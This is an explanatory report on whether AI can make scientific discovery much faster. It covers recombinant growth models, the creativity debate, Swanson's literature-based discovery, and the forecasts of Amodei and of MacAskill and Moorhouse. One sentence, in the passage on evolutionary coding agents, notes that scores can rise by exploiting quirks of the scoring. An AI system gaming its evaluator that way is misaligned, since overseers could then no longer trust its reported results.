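# Can AI make scientific discovery fast? Recombined knowledge, new theories and the time inventions take

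## What is in dispute

Scientists already use artificial intelligence to search the literature, write code and prove theorems. Forecasters, AI researchers and philosophers disagree about whether it will also speed up discovery as a whole, and by how much. Some expect AI to fit decades of progress into a few years. Others expect a modest gain, either because they think AI cannot form the new ideas that major advances depend on, or because they think a shortage of ideas was never what limited discovery.

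The disagreement often starts with a question about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on more text than any scientist could read in many lifetimes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, why the models had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel argued that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much text would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this link points to a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reprinted the question in February and reported that Patel had received no good answers.

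Sixteen months later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* episode of June 2026, Patel admitted to "totally moving the goalpost". By then an AI system had connected known mathematical concepts to refute a conjecture about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Patel now wanted to know whether AI could pose interesting problems, or invent the kind of concept that unifies whole fields. Expert opinion has had to change just as fast. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, listed problems that need "novel insight" among those that most experts thought general-purpose AI could not solve. That July, at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the panel in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) discussed AI systems that had solved a few problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

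### Fast and slow take-off

Writers on AI often use "take-off" for the growth of AI's own abilities. Here it refers to the pace of discovery, meaning how much new knowledge and how many new inventions the world gains in a year. AI systems could become far more capable without a matching rise in the pace of discovery, for example if drug trials still took years.

Fast take-off in discovery means that AI raises this pace at least tenfold within a few years. Slashdot reports Amodei's forecast that AI could bring the next 100 years of discoveries in five to ten years, a ten- to twentyfold speed-up that fits this definition. Slow take-off means that AI raises the pace by only a small multiple, or takes several decades to raise it further. "Slow" is relative here, since a threefold gain would count as slow but still put thirty years of progress into every ten. A tenfold gain that took until 2070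 to arrive would also count as slow. A fivefold gain within a few years fits neither definition, but estimates in this field are too rough for that gap to matter much.

There is no good unit for measuring the pace of discovery. Papers and theorems are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of progress. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) notes that anyone can produce a correct new result by chaining a few well-known facts together. Finding an interesting and important one is harder, and researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion. A "tenfold" speedup is therefore best understood by comparison with history, as ten years bringing as much change as a century used to bring.

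The pace of discovery does not depend on who deserves the credit. Some philosophers hold that only a being with competence in a field, insight into its own limits and broad knowledge can make a discovery, which would rule out AI by definition. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reply with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed an odd regular signal on a radio telescope's chart and could not explain it. The signal came from the first known pulsar. Duede and Friedman count anything that reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge as a discovery. Their definition is more useful for a question about pace, because a new drug cures as many patients whether a person or an AI found it.

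### Retrieval, recombination and new theory

Much of the dispute is about what kind of thinking a discovery requires. Before anyone knew about microbes, a household whose milk kept going sour could have responded in several ways. Someone could have checked a household manual for how many days milk keeps. This is *retrieval*, finding an answer that someone has already recorded. Someone could have packed a wooden chest with ice and stood the jug inside. This is *recombination*, making something new by joining existing ideas, methods or parts. Or someone could have supposed that living things too small to see were feeding on the milk. This would have been a *new theory*, an explanation or framework built on concepts or assumptions absent from earlier knowledge.

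The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a similar map before language models existed. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, defined creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are both new and valuable, and divided it into three kinds:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump is an example.
- **Exploratory creativity** works inside an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting, and finds out what its rules allow.
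- **Transformational creativity** changes or drops one of the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. If every organic molecule is an open string of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was one, and so opened up the chemistry of aromatic compounds.

In Boden's scheme, combinational creativity is recombination, and transformational creativity corresponds to new theory. Retrieval has no place in the scheme because it produces nothing new. Exploratory creativity fits least neatly, but this report groups it with recombination because it works with existing parts and rules. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which turns Boden's kinds into computer procedures, offers a way to tell them apart by whether the change is in the source of the ideas, the candidate solution, or the rules that decide which solutions are admissible.

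An early family of programs called BACON explored within set rules and worked out Ohm's law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion from the data of earlier scientists. But their programmers had primed them to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Boden reports the view that the real breakthrough was to ask whether mathematics describes nature at all, a step the programs did not take. Boden added that professional scientists, including Crick and Watson, spend nearly all of their time exploring. If so, a machine that never changed a rule could still speed up most scientific work, though perhaps not the rare steps that open new areas of research.

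These categories are hard to separate. Boden conceded that there is no clear-cut line between exploring and transforming, because any rule change, however trivial, permits something the old rules forbade, so someone has to judge whether the change is deep.

People disagree about whether even the most famous discoveries were recombinations. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested that Einstein's general relativity might be one, "just connecting together Riemannian geometry and special relativity". The AI researcher Tom Zahavy treats the same theory as a prime example of abduction (inferring a principle that would explain a surprising fact), which he says language models cannot do. Analogies are also hard to classify. In the 1950s mathematicians could not tell apart most pairs of certain abstract systems that behave like endless series of coin tosses or dice rolls. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov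 Sinai solved much of the problem by borrowing entropy, a quantity from the physics of heat, and redefining it. Boden classed analogy as combination, but *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) lists this case among the ways mathematics acquires new concepts.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) attributes the stalemate over Zahavy's "jump" to the lack of a shared formal definition, and proposes one with four steps. Its experiments test only the first two, in which a model must drop its usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out and then find the correct one. Several models managed both steps.

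Telling retrieval from recombination is a more practical difficulty. Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A model that works out a known proof that was not in its training data has produced something new to it, though not new in history. If the proof was in the training data, the model may only have retrieved it. Outsiders often cannot tell which happened, because developers disclose little about their training data.

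### How developers train a language model

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In *pre-training*, they feed billions or trillions of examples to a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. The network predicts the next word or piece of a word in each passage, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its connections to reduce the errors. The network memorizes some text, but mostly it learns internal features that capture patterns, so it can continue a sentence that nobody has written before. In *post-training*, developers refine the model with worked examples and with rewards for answers that people prefer. For mathematics and computer code, they can also reward correctness directly. The model tries different approaches to a problem and receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's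 AI models doesn't provide all the answers* describes.

Critics sometimes say that such a system can only repeat its data. The objection has some merit for pre-training alone, which trains a model to match what people wrote. Training by reward instead teaches a model to produce solutions that earn the reward. As long as a program can check the answer, nobody needs to have written the solution down, so a model could in principle find methods that appear in no text.

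Researchers still debate whether this happens in practice. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small model before and after reward training on 120 problems from a mathematics contest for school students. The training raised its average accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%. The team then built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the answers, and the reward-trained model's choice replaced its own only where the two preferred different next words. About 4% of the hybrid's words came from the reward-trained model, yet it recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the original model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. With 256 attempts at each problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the reward-trained model 61.4%, which suggests that the training had narrowed the range of approaches.

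These results favor the view that reward training mostly brings out abilities the model already had, but they do not settle the matter. An early word influences everything after it, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the original model's. Results from a small model on contest problems are also weak evidence of what reward training does in the largest systems.

Systems that combine search with a checker further complicate the charge that AI only retrieves known results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites computer programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the better ones go back to the model for another round. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tackled more than 50 open problems, matching the best known construction in about 75% of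 them and beating it in about 20%. Retrieval does not explain that 20%, because those constructions were better than any on record.

Recombination of known ideas might still explain a record-breaking result. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of such agents. They point out that a better score can come from a new program structure, from retuning the numbers in an old one, from recombining ideas already in the model, or from exploiting quirks of the scoring. Retuning was the most common edit, and about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Structural changes were among the edits most likely to raise the score, but most of the search effort went to other kinds of edit. A record-breaking result therefore rules out mere repetition, but it doesn't show that the system had a new idea in any deeper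 sense.

### Three positions and what divides them

*Ideas will come fast.* People who expect a fast take-off argue that discovery is largely the recombination of existing ideas, a process for which the economist Martin Weitzman developed a mathematical theory. They argue that AI can search the possible combinations far faster than people can. Some also say AI will form new theories, so no stage of research would have to stay at human speed.

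*New theories are the bottleneck.* Some people see creativity as the bottleneck. They argue that major advances need new theories, and that AI either cannot form these or cannot speed up their formation. In their view, AI may fill in the blanks between known facts, but great discoveries will come as slowly as before. Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face thought AI was only filling in such blanks, according to a Slashdot report of his views.

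Some people think testing limits how fast science advances. In their view, science already has more ideas than it can check, because experiments, clinical trials and construction take time. If so, better ideas from AI would speed up discovery by only a small multiple, unless testing got faster too.

Many people hold a mixture of these views. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, bets that AI will quickly become good at breakthrough ideas, but expects it to share some of the limits of human science, such as sparse data. The claim that creativity is a bottleneck also comes in stronger and weaker forms. Gangloff argues that a system that only recombines existing knowledge could never reach certain kinds of concept, however long it ran, but grants that nobody has proved today's models are such systems. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in Li and Litt (2026,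 *Daniel Litt*), limits his claim to current models, which he says combine known techniques well but struggle to build theories. The van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning* attributes the weakness to how developers train models and suggests changes that might fix it. A limit that comes from training methods could disappear within a few years, so it supports a forecast of slow take-off much less than a permanent limit would.

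The dispute is over three questions. The first is how much of past discovery was recombination. If nearly all of it was, including general relativity, then a machine that can only recombine existing knowledge could go nearly as far as human science has, and the creativity bottleneck would hardly limit it.

If much of past discovery was not recombination, the next question is whether AI can go beyond recombination too, and whether anyone would notice soon enough if it did. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, described the history of group theory, the study of symmetry that grew out of Évariste Galois's work. Reviewers rejected Galois's papers. He died in 1832, Joseph Liouville published the work only in 1846, and a treatise by Camille Jordan gave the theory something like its modern form in 1870. A new concept may need its own kind of testing,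 which took decades in this case.

The remaining question is how much of the time between a problem and a working result is spent finding ideas. If it is half, AI that made finding ideas instant would only double the pace. For a tenfold gain from faster idea generation alone, finding ideas would have to take nine-tenths of the time. These estimates are rough because better ideas would also reduce the time spent testing ideas that fail.

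## How recombining known ideas could drive fast discovery

The case for a fast take-off relies heavily on an economic theory that is older than language models. It holds that each new idea can be combined with others to produce more, so the number of possible ideas grows faster than the number people already have. Economists call the result *recombinant growth*. If the theory is right, there are an enormous number of useful combinations in science that nobody has tried.

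### Weitzman's model

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared research to crossing existing plant varieties at an agricultural station to get better ones. Researchers take two existing ideas, pay to develop the combination, and sometimes end up with a useful new idea. One of Weitzman's examples was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for a light bulb filament before one worked. Other inventors could then use the finished bulb in desk lamps and headlights. Using an idea does not use it up, a property that *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) calls nonrivalry. One new idea can therefore go into any number of later combinations.

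A set of *n* ideas contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Suppose researchers try every pair and a fixed share of them work. Each successful pair yields a new idea, and in the next round researchers try all the pairs that include at least one new idea.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, starts with 100 ideas and assumes that one untried pair in a hundred succeeds. The rest are duds such as "chicken ice cream". Rounding to whole ideas, the process runs like this:

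| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | New ideas | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 150 | 6,225 | 62 | 41% |
| 3 | 212 | 11,191 | 112 | 53% |
| 4 | 324 | 29,960 | 300 | 93% |
| 5 | 624 | 142,050 | 1,421 | 228% |
| 6 | 2,045 | 1,895,614 | 18,956 | 927% |

For three rounds the stock grows by about half each time, which looks like ordinary steady growth. In the sixth round it grows tenfold.

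Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used a similar model to explain the Industrial Revolution. The people in their model combine and modify the goods around them, as real people have done for at least 200,000 years. This produces a very long period of slow change and then a sudden take-off. The take-off is inevitable in the model, but the model does not explain why it happened in Britain in the eighteenth century. The fit with history only weakly supports the theory, since other explanations also predict slow change followed by a steep rise.

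The explosion in the table has not happened in modern economies either, where income per person has grown at a fairly constant rate for a century. Weitzman's explanation was that trying out a combination costs money. If each trial cost $1 million, as the essay supposes, the entire output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would have paid for 21 million trials. That would cover the 1.9 million untried pairs in round six, but not the roughly 218 million in round seven.

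Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model in a way that shows why the number of pairs eventually stops mattering. Let *H* be the number of untried pairs and *R* the research budget. Each pair gets *R*/*H*, and its chance of success rises with that amount. The number of new ideas is *H* times this chance. But *H* grows faster than the economy, so spending per pair shrinks toward zero. At such low spending, the chance of success is nearly proportional to the amount spent, or about *kR*/*H* for some constant *k*. Multiplying by *H* gives about *kR* new ideas, so progress then depends on the budget and on *k*, the number of new ideas per unit of spending.

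Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable form. People who think testing sets the pace of discovery can therefore cite the model too. An AI system that only produced more candidate ideas would add to *H*, which has already dropped out of the equation. To speed up discovery, AI would have to raise *k*, either by making ideas cheaper to develop or by directing money to the pairs most likely to work. If it raised *k* tenfold, the same budget would yield ten times as many new ideas.

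### Links that specialists miss

Researchers in Weitzman's model can see every possible pair of ideas, but real researchers see few of them because nobody can learn more than a small part of what is known. The economist Benjamin Jones called this problem the *burden of knowledge*. As knowledge grows, newcomers must either study longer to reach the frontier of a field or choose a narrower field.

*Modeling Creativity and Technological Leadership* (Acemoglu, 2016) connects the burden to Weitzman's theory. If an invention joins ideas from two lines of products, the inventor has to master both, which gets harder as the number of earlier improvements to each grows. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) cites the older age at which scientists finish their doctorates and the larger size of research teams as signs that the burden is growing. Teams help only if someone already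 suspects which two specialists should talk to each other.

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used only published papers to show that specialization can hide connections between findings. Some of the papers dealt with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress narrows the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes, turning the skin white or blue and often causing pain. These papers reported that patients tended to have unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped easily, and vessels that constricted too readily. Other papers dealt with fish oil, which interested heart researchers because the Inuit of Greenland ate a lot of fish and had little heart disease. They reported that fish oil thinned the blood, made platelets less likely to clump, and relaxed the vessels.

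Swanson combined the two sets of findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. Nobody had published the suggestion before, and the two groups of papers almost never cited each other. Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". They arise when one literature connects A with B, another connects B with C, and nobody has read both and connected A with C.

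A small trial gave the idea some support in 1989. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil and then exposed their hands to cold. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the cold no longer triggered an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The trial was too small to establish a treatment, but it showed that someone can find a hypothesis worth testing just by reading published research.

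This is almost exactly the kind of discovery Dwarkesh Patel asked about, in which facts about a shared symptom suggest a remedy. It required no new theory, and both literatures would be in the training data of a language model trained on medical papers. In 1988 Swanson proposed another link, between magnesium deficiency and migraine. But we can't tell from two good examples how many such links remain. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program called Arrowsmith that listed the terms two literatures had in common. A person still had to go through the lists and decide which connections deserved attention, which turned out to be harder than finding possible links.

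### Simultaneous discovery

If a discovery mostly needs the right ingredients, people with the same ingredients should often make the same discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It included calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both proposed. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once a culture has the elements for it.

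The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in 1961. He held that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries are credited to one person only because others working towards them stopped when they saw the published result. Merton still recognised genius, but as the ability to do the work of many less gifted people. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 simultaneous discoveries, and it took many other scientists to match them. On this view, enough less gifted people could replace a genius. If that is right, large numbers of AI systems might do the same, even if none of them was especially brilliant.

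Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that ingredients matter, but much weaker evidence that the last step is easy. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, explained why by imagining a thousand blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples are left on the tree, 368 are grabbed by one person each, 184 by two people, 61 by three and 15 by four. Pure chance produces nearly the same pattern as the 264 simultaneous discoveries that Merton and Elinor Barber had collected, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four.

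Yet each person under the tree has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking any particular apple. If enough researchers are looking, several can make the same discovery even if it is extremely hard for each of them.

The discovery of natural selection fits this reading. Darwin and Wallace both credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population, published in 1798. Darwin saw what it implied for animals and plants when he read it in 1838, and Wallace saw this in 1858. The theory needed other ideas too, but many naturalists had read the essay in those sixty years and knew how much animals and plants vary, and hardly any of them reached the same conclusion. It is also easy to exaggerate how often people make the *same* discovery. The historian Thomas Kuhn examined a dozen scientists who often share the credit for the conservation of energy, and found that their proposals differed noticeably.

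A hard last step does not rule out a fast take-off, because AI could supply many more searchers. But many of them would pursue the same discoveries. In Price's story, where apples stand for discoveries, people take 63% of the apples. Ten times as many people would take practically all of them, a gain of only about 60%. Copies of a single AI model would probably do worse, since they would tend to reach for the same apples. Discovery could stay ten times as fast only if each round of discoveries made new ones possible just as quickly, as new ideas do in Weitzman's model.

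### AI as a search through combinations

Agrawal and colleagues combine the burden of knowledge and the search for good combinations in one model. If the total stock of ideas is *A*, a single researcher can draw on *A*^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1 and measures access to knowledge. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can draw on 10 ideas out of 100 but only 100 out of 10,000, so the accessible share falls from 10% to 1% as the stock grows.

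Researchers in this model can combine any number of ideas, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs. One hundred accessible ideas allow 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. If *Z* is the number of combinations, discoveries are proportional to (*Z*^θ − 1)/θ, where θ measures how well researchers can search them. As θ approaches zero, discoveries rise only in line with the number of accessible ideas, as they would if inventors started from something that already worked and changed one component at a time. With a higher θ, researchers can search more of the combinations, and discoveries rise with the number of combinations rather than just the number of ideas.

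AI can raise φ with tools that find the relevant papers, and θ with systems that predict which combinations will work. Agrawal and colleagues give two examples of such predictions from biology. Atomwise predicts which molecules might make good drugs, and Deep Genomics predicts what a change in DNA will do inside a cell. In both cases there are far too many possibilities to test one by one.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ eventually returns to zero, because the number of combinations will outgrow what any AI system can handle. Under this assumption, better prediction brings a burst of discoveries but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, while better access to knowledge raises that rate permanently. If θ instead settled even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. The model's long-run forecast therefore depends on an assumption about future AI that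 nobody can test yet.

In the formula for long-run growth, the growth rate is proportional to 1/(1 − φ), so raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase growth by a quarter. A tenfold increase would require raising φ from 0.5 to 0.95. A researcher could then draw on about 6,300 of 10,000 ideas, compared with 100 when φ is 0.5. No person could use that many, but a language model that has read most of the published literature might come close, if it can use what it has read as well as a specialist can.

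However, a burst of ten or twenty years would be enough for a fast take-off, even without a permanent change, and the model allows such a burst. Agrawal and colleagues do not estimate how large it would be, and write that AI could change the production of knowledge "perhaps modestly, perhaps dramatically".

### Distant ideas and competition

AI could help researchers find links between distant fields, as Swanson did, or make small improvements more quickly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how companies would choose between the two. Each company decides how far apart the ideas it combines should be. Combinations of distant ideas succeed less often but add more knowledge when they do. AI carries out a share of the research tasks and makes every combination easier, distant ones proportionally more so. A company that succeeds has a monopoly until the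 next innovation replaces its product.

When AI does few research tasks, automating more of them leads companies to combine more distant ideas. But AI also helps their rivals. A breakthrough that joins distant fields opens up more opportunities for everyone, so the company behind it loses its monopoly sooner. As automation rises, companies therefore eventually go back to combining ideas that are close together. In the main simulation, this happens when AI does about 80% of the research tasks, but knowledge keeps growing because innovations arrive so much more often. In a version where breakthroughs are more useful to rivals and more companies can enter, it happens at about 25%. Growth in that version peaks when AI does about 70% of the tasks and then slows.

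These percentages depend on illustrative settings and are not forecasts. Bazzichi and colleagues also assume the special advantage for distant ideas, and they mention evidence against it. In a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. However, companies in the model retreat to nearby ideas only because they depend on monopoly profits. University scientists and public laboratories have different incentives and produce much of the research that joins distant fields.

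An AI system's abilities do not determine how people will use it, which matters for whether take-off is fast. People might use even a system that was very good at combining ideas from distant fields mostly for minor improvements, because those paid better.

### Most combinations are worthless

All of these arguments depend on finding the few good combinations among the many bad ones. In the worked example, the total number of trials rises with the number of pairs, but the number of trials per success stays at 100 because the success rate never falls. In reality, the success rate could fall a long way as the easy combinations run out.

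Charles Jones later built a model in which combinations vary in quality and researchers look for ones that beat the current best. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* uses a bell curve centered on zero to show how this gets harder as technology improves. If the best technology so far scores 0, half of new combinations will beat it. If it scores 1, about one in six will. If it scores 5, researchers have to go through more than 3 million combinations on average to find a better one. In Jones's model, the supply of combinations grows fast enough to make up for this, and progress stays steady. But that result requires people to sort through the possibilities for free and spend money only on the promising ones, and progress slows down if sorting isn't free.

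The essay also gives reasons to doubt that computers could do the sorting. A stock of 266 ideas has about as many possible combinations as the observable universe has atoms, and the US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed classes. But these comparisons include combinations of every size, even those that join a hundred ideas at once. The 150,000 classes form only about 11 billion pairs, which a computer could score one by one. Exhaustive search is therefore realistic for links like Swanson's, but hopeless for inventions with many parts that all have to fit together.

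Defenders of the recombination argument reply that good researchers do not search exhaustively either. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described a sleepless night, after too much coffee, when ideas collided until pairs locked together. By morning he had proved that a new class of functions exists. He said that useless combinations hardly ever entered an inventor's mind. Experience had taught him which ideas were worth combining, and a machine might learn this from examples.

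Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, identify two decisions where this kind of judgement matters. A scientist must first choose which small part of the space to search, and then decide whether a combination found there is good enough to pursue. Bardhi and Callander, in *Recombinant Search*, show why these decisions are difficult. In their model, predicting whether a new idea will work generally means considering every idea already tried. A human scientist cannot do that, so an AI system with a much larger memory might have an advantage.

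Even an imperfect filter could greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose one pair in a hundred is good, and an AI system approves 90% of the good pairs and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 pairs it would approve 90 good ones and 990 bad ones, so researchers would need 12 trials for each success instead of 100. In a harder field, where only one pair in 10,000 was good, the same filter would still improve the odds about ninefold, but each success would take more than 1,100 trials. In both cases, learned judgement of this quality would give close to a tenfold gain for the same testing budget.

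Whether AI can judge that well depends on the field. Drug research is promising because chemists have records of many earlier attempts and, as the economist Songyuan Teng describes, already work by varying and recombining known structures. In *Superhuman Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl find that AI predictions can raise the expected value of such a search. They also find that, depending on the kind of innovation, better predictions can either reduce the demand for testing or increase it by giving laboratories more promising candidates to test.

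Other fields have much less data to learn from. In *AI in Science*, the same economists assume human judgement will stay hard to replace in those fields for about ten years, but they offer no proof. A filter that learns from past successes is also likely to be least reliable for ideas that least resemble them, and some of the most important discoveries looked like bad ideas at first.

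## Forecasts of a century of discovery in a decade

Theories of recombinant growth explain how AI could speed up discovery, but they rarely predict by how much or how soon. Two detailed forecasts both predict about a century of progress in a decade. Dario Amodei bases his on how discoveries happen in biology, while the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organization Forethought, base theirs on the total amount of research that people and machines can do.

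### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He wrote that this progress could eliminate most cancer, prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work alone for weeks and direct experiments through laboratory equipment or human assistants. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, which Amodei called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

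The tenfold figure rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Amodei thought that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came from small projects that few people thought promising, and most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

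Amodei also argued that many of these discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, yet took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. The example is weak because part of that delay was a wait for experiments: for most of that time, nobody had shown what CRISPR did in bacteria. The other numbers are Amodei's estimates as a former biologist, and the essay gives no count of discoveries to support them.

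Amodei granted that intelligence has limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, experiments often have to be run one after another, some data do not exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He was therefore very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, though open to 1,000 years in five to ten. Clinical trials worried him less. He argued that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. The COVID-19 mRNA vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

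### How the forecast has changed

Since 2024 Amodei has predicted the same speed-up but become less definite about when it will start. In the essay he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2025 he guessed that AI would be better than all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated his definition of powerful AI. Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?* reports that he extended the forecast from biology to scientific and economic progress in general. In a 2026 interview he gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, according to the summary in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

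That summer Amodei was more cautious about science itself. At an Anthropic event on June 30, he said he did not expect the compression within two years and that it might be a decade away, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. In July he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress a year. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. In September he argued for slowing AI development to gain a year or two for safety work, PBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

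Amodei was bolder in November, when he said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. For both statements to hold, the compression would have to start after mid-2028 and finish before the end of 2036, which leaves about eight years. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so the June statement is probably the better guide to what Amodei expects. Even in his speech at the company's stock market debut, he described AI's results in biology as preliminary and said that trials take time, as Expansión's *La IA “te necesita”* (2026) reports.

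Other laboratories make similar predictions. According to Financial Express, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has suggested that AI could cut a decade of drug discovery work to a few weeks.

### The argument from research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a broader forecast for technology as a whole. To show what a century in a decade would mean, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast. People would have walked on the moon in 1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

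Their argument is that research effort drives technological progress, and that AI could make this effort grow far faster than it ever has. They measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to make the same contribution. The number of human researchers grows slowly. AI's contribution can grow through better models, cheaper running costs and more computer chips. The figures behind the argument vary a lot in quality:

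| Quantity | Growth or date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human research effort | About 4% a year | Estimated from research spending |
| Computing power used to train leading models | 4.5-fold a year | Estimated from training runs since 2010 |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3-fold a year | Estimated from past models |
| Gains from post-training | 3-fold a year | Informal estimate by Anthropic |
| Efficiency of running models | 10-fold a year | Inferred mainly from falling prices |
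| Computing power for running models | 2.5-fold a year | Rough estimate |
| AI research effort | 25-fold a year | Calculated from the two rows above |
| AI effort equals human effort | Within two decades | Judgment |
| AI effort after that | 5-fold to 25-fold a year | Assumed scenarios |

The 25-fold figure is the product of the figures in the two rows above it. If running a model costs a tenth as much as last year and there are 2.5 times as many chips, a developer can run 25 times as many copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort therefore grows about 600 times as fast as human effort, based on yearly growth of 2,400% against 4%. Measured by how often each doubles, AI effort still grows about 80 times as fast.

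This growth matters little while AI does only a small part of all research. The forecast therefore depends on AI effort catching up with human effort, which the pair call parity. In 2025 they thought this likely within two decades and possible well within one. According to Forethought's newsletter, the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out". As evidence, the pair noted that the length of the machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by the evaluator METR in November 2026, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks.

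In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario for the decade after parity, a lack of electricity stops developers from making training runs any larger, but AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, AI also improves its own software, each improvement helps produce the next, and effort grows about a hundred-trillion-fold. They think there is a roughly even chance that this feedback loop would keep accelerating AI progress.

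### Why more research buys less progress

A ten-million-fold increase in effort would not bring ten million times the progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how much research it takes to keep technologies improving at a steady rate. It divides research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get an "effective number of researchers", then divides a technology's growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

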